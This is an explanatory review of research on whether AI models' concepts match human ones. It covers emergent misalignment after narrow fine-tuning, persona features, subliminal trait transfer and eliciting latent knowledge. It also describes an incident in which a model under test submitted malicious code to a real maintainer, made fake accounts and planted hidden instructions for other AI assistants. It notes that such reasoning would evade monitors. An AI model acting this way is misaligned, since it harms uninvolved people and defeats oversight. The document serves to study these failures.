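Even perfect convergence among models wouldn't show that they had converged on human concepts. The studies of convergence compare vision models with language models and include no human participants. The models also have similarities that people don't share, including their architectures and their training data from the same internet. Those similarities could lead them to agree with one another, even on mistakes.

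Direct comparisons with people give only modest support to the idea that stronger models are more human-like. Among the 77 open models, larger ones tended to match people better (a correlation of 0.45 with the number of weights). But some of them matched people better than GPT-5.4, which Studdiford and colleagues also tested and which had much higher benchmark scores. Fedzechkina and colleagues found no real difference between models with 1 billion and 12 billion weights. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that models that were better at naming things from descriptions had more similar concept structures, while weak models differed from one another in various ways. However, they compared the models with Llama 3, not with people. None of these studies directly tests the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same useful concepts.

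Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a deeper difficulty, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose two models each have an activation pattern that appears whenever they process a picture of a dog, and sometimes when they process one of a horse in poor light. Even if their distance tables agreed perfectly, we wouldn't know whether the pattern represents dogs and sometimes appears by mistake, or represents something like "dog or dimly lit horse", which people have no word for. Landau and Keren argue that researchers can only decide between these by finding out what the rest of the model does with the pattern.

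## Why does fine-tuning on one task change behaviour on others?

Fine-tuning can also reveal which things a model groups together. Suppose a developer trains a model to give bad advice about car repairs, and its medical advice becomes bad too. The developer intended to change only the car advice, but the training changed something the model also uses for medicine. Training on one task affects others through connections the model already has, so which tasks change is evidence about its internal structure.

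### Insecure code

In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and extends it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered only with code containing a security flaw that no comment pointed out. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. But it also praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice and said that AIs should enslave humans.

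The researchers measured the effect by asking eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on the questions and the scoring. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate for GPT-4o was only 6% on a longer list of 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

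In the most informative control, the model trained on the same insecure code, but the users in the examples explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the assistant appears to have.

Another control rules out a simple loss of safety training. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious, while the insecure-code models showed broader malice but typically still refused openly harmful requests. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained before the insecure-code fine-tuning, so the connection between insecure code and malice doesn't require the later stages of training. That test is harder to interpret, because the pretrained model answered every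 question with code and the researchers had to embed their questions in a web application.

### The persona account

According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the result is surprising because people describe the training task with one concept ("producing insecure code") and its effect with another ("being generally evil"). The paper proposes that the model connects the two through personas. A persona is a character, with its traits and manner, that a model has learned from text to produce.

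During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones. Later training makes it write mostly as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code then rewards any change that makes such code more probable, and writing more like a malicious character is one such change. The model has learned that character as a whole, including opinions and habits unrelated to code, so these become more probable too.

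Jiang's idea is that a model infers a writer's hidden intention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the writer being a careful assistant and 0.01 to the writer being a saboteur. A careful assistant puts a flaw in the code 2% of the time, and a saboteur does so 80% of the time. After one flawed reply, the probability of a saboteur rises to 0.29, and after two it is 0.94. If the user had asked for flawed code, both writers would probably have supplied it, so the reply would barely change these probabilities. Gradient descent doesn't perform this calculation, but the example shows why the classroom request could make such a difference.

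Which character the model moves towards depends on the training data, and also on which characters it has learned and which habits it associates with each. Careless beginners write insecure code too, but if the model had moved towards that character, we would expect sloppy answers rather than praise for dictators.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features. One feature that stood out was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers.

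A single evil character doesn't explain all the results, though. Wang and colleagues also trained models on wrong advice in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance, and each dataset caused broad misalignment. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave harmful advice.

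Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written reply, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was drawing on a representation it already had. In its written reasoning, one model described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

### Removing a persona before it forms

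Features found after fine-tuning could be a by-product of it. Nadaf therefore looked for a persona structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker.

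For each of four fields, Nadaf kept the subspace defined by the four directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, that best captured this difference. The subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces, so the model represented reckless speakers in much the same way whether they discussed medicine or code. Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from a model during fine-tuning on bad advice, or added it to the model that had not been fine-tuned.

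| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with nothing removed; 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from the weight gradients instead | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |
| Add it to the untouched model's activations | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random direction |

Weight gradients determine how training changes the weights. Removing the subspace from these gradients had almost no effect, probably because many different weight changes can activate the same pattern. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations only after fine-tuning, about a third of the misalignment disappeared, so a trained model may also produce misalignment in other ways.

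The drop to 0.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because with the subspace removed, the model no longer gave bad advice even in the field it was trained on. If it never learned the narrow behaviour, that behaviour could not have spread to other fields. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the capacity to represent a bad character at all. The result for the untouched model avoids this problem, but Nadaf built the subspace from descriptions of a reckless speaker, so it is not very surprising that adding it makes the model reckless. This result doesn't show that fine-tuning works through the same subspace.

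More direct evidence comes from Nadaf, who calculated how the first training update would change the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the update from insecure code raised that probability more than the update from the same code with an educational purpose. The difference was small, about 7% of the effect the two updates shared, and an update from harmless chat raised the probability more than either. After full training, the models' answers did not reproduce the contrast that motivated the persona account. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%.

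The persona account also predicts that bad advice spread across four fields should cause more misalignment than the same amount in one, because it is stronger evidence that the model is imitating a bad author. Nadaf found a small effect of this kind in the probabilities of misaligned answers, but no reliable effect in the answers themselves.

### Villains in the training text

If models learn bad characters from pretraining text, fine-tuning on stories about villains might bring those characters out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this on open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first looked for features that increased during harmful fine-tuning, as Wang and colleagues had done. Adding a single feature to Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Random features almost never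 had such an effect.

They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. The models' pretraining data is secret, so they used an open collection of similar text. They found descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. But fine-tuning on dialogues that GPT-4o-mini invented from the same documents produced misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with few incoherent ones. The villainous content contributed to this, since dialogues based on random documents produced a rate of only 4.0% in the model that had reached 10.4%.

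Vetter and colleagues suggest that the dialogues link the role of the assistant to a character the model has already learned. A dialogue shows the assistant talking like a villain, whereas a web page about a villain shows only that villains exist. The researchers couldn't tell whether the effect depended on the dialogue format or on something about the way models write.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site and found that these did cause broad misalignment. Since no model had written the answers, this suggests that the format matters. But the two studies measured different things. Vetter and colleagues counted only coherent answers, while one of the scores Zhang and colleagues used also falls when answers become confused.

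Training on the most upvoted chemistry answers also caused some misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones. Good chemistry answers seem unlikely to suggest a malicious author, so some of the effect may come from the model losing part of its earlier safety training, which can happen when a model trains on almost anything new.

### Ordinary similarity

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on one task can change behaviour on others without involving a persona. In their view, a model that learns a new way to respond to some prompts will respond similarly to other prompts that it represents in a similar way. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning, and expected more harmful responses to the closer prompts.

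In its simplest form, the persona account says that the model switches to a bad character everywhere. The two accounts then make different predictions:

| Test | Switch of persona | Similarity to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions unlike the training data | As much misalignment as elsewhere | Less |
| Rewrite bad advice as code, then ask ordinary questions | Little change | Much less misalignment |
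| Give the same insecure code a harmless purpose | Much less misalignment | Little change, unless the purpose alters how the model represents the prompts |
| Remove a persona subspace during training | Little or no misalignment | No special effect |

On the first test, the evidence favours similarity. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, prompts further from the training data led to less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the original models the correlation was only −0.07, so fine-tuning created the pattern. The correlation is this strong partly because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer that worked best. For three of the four sets of training data, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful.

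Zhang and colleagues support the general idea with a different method. They predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how misaligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning, using only the activations that each prompt produced before it. The choice of training data must account for some of the rest.

Format also affects how much misalignment appears. Li and colleagues rewrote requests for advice to look like code, and code to look like requests for advice. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when a question asked for a reply in the form of code.

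The third and fourth tests favour the persona explanation, based on the classroom control and Nadaf's intervention. However, the classroom result did not recur in Nadaf's model, and the intervention also blocked the narrow task.

Li and colleagues also dispute that misalignment has one common direction in a model's activations. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 is identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. The models that Nadaf compared had all trained on bad advice, which may explain why their directions looked alike. Misaligned models may still share other mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that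 move information between tokens, and three of the top five were in the same places in every fine-tuned model it tested.

Li and colleagues' most direct argument against personas compares fine-tuning with telling a model to be evil. In the instructed models, harmfulness had almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08), but the models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 in one model, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in another. An instruction to be evil also applies explicitly to the whole conversation, whereas fine-tuning may bring out a character more strongly in situations that resemble the training data.

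Similarity also fails to explain some large effects. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers could change by more than 50 points out of 100. Distance hardly predicted these changes, but a direction the researchers fitted to the harmfulness scores was a much better predictor.

Similarity helps predict which prompts a change will affect, but it doesn't explain why training on flawed code should produce malice rather than, say, carelessness. The persona account explains the malice but, in its simple form, predicts that it will spread more evenly across prompts than it does. The most plausible combination of the two accounts is that fine-tuning strengthens traits the model associates with the training examples, and that these traits appear more strongly in responses to prompts that are more like those examples.

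A third possibility is that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to distinguish characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a morality questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code, though it also rose to 48% after training on secure code. The model showed no detectable loss of general knowledge. So the training may make the model's characters cruder as well as more harmful.

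### How far a behaviour spreads

Even without knowing the mechanism, researchers can sometimes predict how much a behaviour will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from four families in many different ways. They compared how often each model misbehaved in the field it had trained on (*p*) and in a new one (*p*′), and found that

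$$\Phi^{-1}(p') \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α = −0.5 and β = 0.6 (invented values), a model that gives unsafe answers 50% of the time in its own field would give them 31% of the time in the new one. If the rate in its own field were 84%, the rate in the new one would be 54%.

The values of α and β depend on the two fields, but one line usually fitted all five models well. Medical advice and home-repair advice, for example, therefore seem to be about as closely related in one model as in another. Among the exceptions, one model's unsafe medical answers rose much less steeply than the others' after training on extreme sports.

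How far a trained behaviour spreads depends on the behaviour as well as the field. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to flatter users when giving legal advice, and the models flattered users about equally often when giving financial advice. For flattery, the models hardly seem to separate these fields. Unsafe advice spread less completely, and even less when the researchers updated only the last three layers.

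### Spread from harmless data

Behaviour can spread unexpectedly even when the training data is harmless. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot whose developer rewarded it for using metaphors about creatures while it had a "nerdy" persona. The habit spread, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

Zhao and colleagues reproduced this spread in 120 small fine-tuned models. Each learned one behaviour, such as mentioning goblins, under a single system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation). The habit tended to spread further when the activations under that prompt resembled those of the model's default persona. In Qwen3-4B, distance from the default had a correlation of 0.72 with how well the habit stayed confined to its training prompt. The model's behaviour under "You are a helpful assistant"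 seems to be the basis for its behaviour under other prompts, though a developer who trains a habit there may think of it as one setting among many.

Training on harmless facts about a person can also have broad effects, which Betley and others described in December 2025 as a form of "weird generalization". In an invented example, a model trains on answers in which it was born in Corsica, trained as an artillery officer and married a woman named Joséphine. Each fact fits many people, but together they point to Napoleon, and the model might then recommend invading Russia. This is the same kind of inference as in the saboteur example. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses biographical facts in the prompt as one of several ways to give a model a historical persona.

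In subliminal learning, a model picks up a behaviour from data that people can't see any connection to. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on these lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards.

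Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. When a teacher model was trained on insecure code, student models fine-tuned only on number lists it generated gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The test questions asked for answers in a format similar to the number lists, which may have strengthened the effect.

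The numbers don't contain a code that any model could read. They had no effect when the researchers put them in the prompt instead of training on them, and usually none on students built from a different base model. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain why. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let Δ_T be the small change that gave the teacher its preference. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number task respond to changes in its weights. If the student takes one small step of size η towards copying the teacher's outputs, then for a squared-error loss its weights change by approximately

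$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's, and it almost always moves the student some way towards the teacher's preference, whatever the task. If the two models start from different weights, their matrices differ and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers only small steps, while real fine-tuning takes many. But it shows that two behaviours can be connected only because they depend on the same weights, even when the data contains no shared concept that a person or the model could detect.

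Subliminal learning may partly explain some results on emergent misalignment. For example, Betley and colleagues found misalignment in GPT-4o after training it on number lists written by a copy of GPT-4o that had been instructed to be evil. But subliminal learning can't easily explain the results of Vetter and colleagues, who trained Gemma models on dialogues written by a different model, GPT-4o-mini. It also can't explain the reinforcement learning experiments, which had no teacher's text to copy.

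## When does divergence matter, and does it call for alignment?

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers because they had thought of the training task as "writing insecure code", and the model's behaviour changed along quite different lines. The general worry about such mismatches rests on an argument:

1. People predict what a model will do by using human concepts.
2. They use the same concepts to write instructions, choose training targets and set rules for monitoring.
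3. They use models in situations that training and testing did not cover.
4. So if a model's internal structure diverges from what people expect and nobody notices, the model may do things that nobody intended.

The conclusion also requires that the divergence affect behaviour in those new situations, which is not among the premises. A code editor that looks up brackets instead of counting them could satisfy all three premises and never cause any trouble.

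### Predicting a model from one answer

Someone who sees a model answer a college physics question correctly will probably expect it to do elementary maths too. That is a good inference about a person, since hardly anyone learns physics before arithmetic, but it may not hold for a language model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such inferences and how well those inferences fit real models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

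They start from a formula for how well a model *f* performs on the questions that people actually give it:

$$\text{performance}(f)=\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

Here *t* is 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x|f) is the share of questions put to the model that are *x*. A benchmark fixes these shares in advance. In practice, people choose questions according to what they think the model can do, so a better model can perform worse. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user soon learns A's limits and asks it only arithmetic questions, which it always gets right. After seeing B solve a multivariable problem, the user assumes it can do all of calculus and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, so B gets a third of them wrong.

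In the survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Most random pairs of questions didn't lead people to change their estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that were more likely to do so. They collected 18,972 responses.

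People's revisions followed a pattern that the early model BERT could learn. It predicted which pairs would change people's estimates with a score of 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60. Real models often did not fit the pattern. When people saw that Llama 2 (70B) had worked out a figure in an economics problem, they became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked one footballer through several changes of position, then failed on an almost identical question about a teammate.

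The researchers next scored eight models on how well people's beliefs matched their performance. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will get a question right, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that question is

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

The researchers then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α reflects how costly mistakes are. At α = 1, it represents a user who relies on the model when more than 50% sure of it, and at α = 99, one who has to be 99% sure. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

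| How sure the user must be | Alpaca (7B) | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for the relaxed user and worst for the most cautious one. The researchers conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence. But at the 99% threshold, the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. Scores at that threshold depend almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and GPT-4 presumably got fewer wrong than the others. The beliefs also came from the BERT predictor. Because the pairs were random, the first answer in most of them had little bearing on the second question. It is safer to conclude from the 99% scores that, for every model,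 people would have given the wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right.

The evidence for the premise itself is stronger. People generalise about models systematically, and their conclusions can be badly wrong. The models in the study are old, and current ones would have no trouble with the footballers. People's habits of inference may last longer, though Vafa and colleagues expect these to change too as people get used to the technology. The study didn't examine the inside of any model, so we can't tell whether the failures came from unfamiliar internal structure or from gaps in ability, but a user who relies on a wrong answer is equally badly off in either case.

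### Goals and rules in human terms

The second premise hardly needs evidence, because people can only write rules in their own concepts. How often something goes wrong as a result matters more.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., *Nature*, 2024) reports a well-known case. The researchers gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in standard American English, and asked about the people who had written them. The texts didn't mention race. The models described the speakers of African American English more negatively, matched them with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, more often convicted them and sentenced them to death. Models trained on human feedback gave much more favourable descriptions when asked about Black people explicitly, but that training had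 not reduced the prejudice against the dialect.

The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the result doesn't measure current systems, but it still illustrates the premise well. Raters marked down the racism they recognised, which was mostly explicit, and the models' associations with dialect survived. But these associations closely resembled old human stereotypes. The models had diverged from what their developers expected the training to achieve, not from human ways of thinking, so making their representations more like people's would not have helped.

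Instructions also leave things out. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that was keeping a secret for someone other than its owner. To protect the secret, it destroyed its own mail server, which left the owner unable to use it too. The agent could have asked the other person to change their password instead. The paper compares this to the frame problem in early AI, when programmers had to write explicit rules for everything an action would leave unchanged. According to the paper, the agent didn't understand the consequences of what it did. But it may have been able to describe them if asked, and failed to use that knowledge when it acted. One episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

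### Beyond the training cases

The third premise is true of any general-purpose product. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants a model to answer clients' emails, a task with no benchmark of its own. But large models train on so much text that few requests are entirely new to them, so whether a case lies outside training is a matter of degree. Some of the taxi models failed after a few forced detours, so even a small departure from training can be enough to cause errors.

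Rare failures are also hard to find in advance. Suppose a divergence causes a bad answer in one use out of 100,000. A test with 1,000 cases has about a 1% chance of turning one up. If people then use the model ten million times, it will give about 100 bad answers. A distinction that seldom affects the next token will seldom affect a test score, for the same reason that it has little effect in pretraining.

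Testing a model in one format may also reveal little about how it behaves in another. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) contains 4,335 tasks that make an AI agent choose between values that conflict, as honesty and loyalty might. It gave four widely used models identical dilemmas, once as multiple-choice questions and once as tasks to carry out. The same model showed very different priorities in the two formats. Some of the difference could come from the scoring, because judging which values a long series of actions expresses is much harder than marking a multiple-choice answer. Still, a developer with only the multiple-choice results would have had a poor basis for predicting the agent's behaviour.

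### The attack on a software maintainer

The most detailed evidence on the argument's conclusion comes from an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how good Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was at hacking. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

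In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so an obvious explanation was that it had honestly mistaken real people for fictional ones.

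Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited it in up to 16 places to imply or state that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the results of its actions. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

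The edits changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model seems to encode the distinction without using it, like the driver who knows the speed limit but matches the traffic. The prohibition cut attacks from 100% of runs to 12%, so the model was reading the summary and could act on it. But the facts alone had no effect, although most people would take "this man is real and has nothing to do with the exercise" as reason enough not to attack him.

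The result has other possible explanations. The model may have worked out that the attack was harmful only when the question prompted it to, and nobody probed its activations to check. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. Or the model may have taken the harm into account but given more weight to finishing its task. In that case it had the human concept and used it, but its priorities differed. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the training meant to make the model behave well generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training to test this.

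They also found that the model's bad arguments consistently favored the same conclusion. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely cause is a drive to complete tasks.

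Such reasoning undermines monitoring rules, which also depend on human concepts. A monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of intended harm will find few if the model has concluded that nobody is there to be harmed. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

Six of the seven models in the replay, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The result depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models. In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target 60% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7%. The other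 four models did so 1% of the time or less.

All of these were simulations, and the models sometimes noticed. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they may have become better behaved or just better at recognising a test. They suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of its runs.

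### Translating a goal into new concepts

Mythos 5 could at least describe the situation in human terms when asked. Theorists have worried for longer about a system whose concepts have no obvious counterpart for the things people care about. A system's ontology is the kinds of things and states of affairs that its model of the world contains, and ontology identification is the problem of locating, among the system's concepts, the things that people's goals refer to.

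de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces one ontology with another. Suppose that its programmers describe the world in terms of classical physics and give it the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its picture of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

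A goal defined entirely by what the agent's sensors receive, such as a reward signal, wouldn't change with the ontology. De Blanc rejects this solution because people care about the world itself, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may find ways to manipulate.

His alternative is to translate the goal. Let U be the function that gives each old state its value, and let φ be a map that takes each new state to the old states it might correspond to, with a probability for each. The value of a new state *s* is then

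$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s_0}\varphi(s_0\mid s)\,U(s_0)$$

To find φ, he looks for the pair of maps between the two ontologies, one in each direction, that best lets each simulate the other. Under these maps, both ontologies should make similar predictions about what the agent will see and what each action will do.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell when it is at either end, but the middle squares look alike. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map that his program found was roughly this:

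| Square in the new corridor | Square in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated goal gives the new right-hand end a value of 1 and every other square 0, which is surely what the programmers would want. But this goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the end of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand in the second square, the same map would have given a value of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the third, even though standing in the third square might be far from what the programmers intended.

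De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also requires every state of both ontologies to be written out. Nobody has even one such ontology for a language model, because researchers have to discover its latent structure. The gap in a trained model also exists from the start, without a sudden change in its physics.

### Two ways to answer a question

If a model's concepts are hard to find, people might train it to explain what it knows in human concepts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines why this might fail and sets out the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) approach to the problem, which it calls ELK. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the core difficulty as how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, a problem closely related to ontology identification.

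"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after any series of actions, and another part searches for actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears to be in place after a thief has taken it. People watching the video can't see the tampering, but the predictor may well represent it, because it needs to track what is happening in the room to forecast the video.

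So the developers train a reporter, another component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in plain language. They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. But at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

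| What the camera shows | What happened | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond in its place | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond in its place | A thief took it and tampered with the camera | Yes | No |

Both reporters give the correct answer in every case that people can label correctly, so they have the same training loss. Adding examples of tampering that people have spotted doesn't help, because the human simulator gets those right too. The reporters differ only when people are mistaken, and nobody can write a correct label for those cases.

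Training may then produce whichever reporter is simpler to learn. If the predictor's concept of a diamond in a vault is close to the human one, translating it may be simple, and training has a good chance of producing the honest reporter. If the predictor's concepts are very different, translation might be long and complicated, and imitating a person could be easier to learn. Divergence therefore makes it harder to get an honest answer about what the model knows, including how its concepts differ from ours.

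The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000 each, and *ELK prize results* lists a counterexample for each of the main approaches. One proposal was based on the idea that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in the answers. For example, in a series of thefts, a thief might put a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, faster each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the video looks normal. The direct translator's answers hardly change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "gone" to "there". Developers could therefore penalise sudden switches.

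ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its information as something like a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" into a sentence barely changes the list but greatly changes what it describes. A direct translator's answers would therefore change abruptly all the time, so the penalty would favour the wrong reporter.

These counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, and a guarantee is the standard ARC set itself. They don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and some of them are far-fetched. For instance, one proposal compresses the predictor's state before the reporter reads it, and ARC wasn't sure that the counterexample to it was computationally feasible. Christiano has also set a more modest target. In the abstract of a talk also called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, he argues that a method could do much to make powerful AI safe to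 deploy even if it worked only when the model's knowledge is clear and simple to put into human terms.

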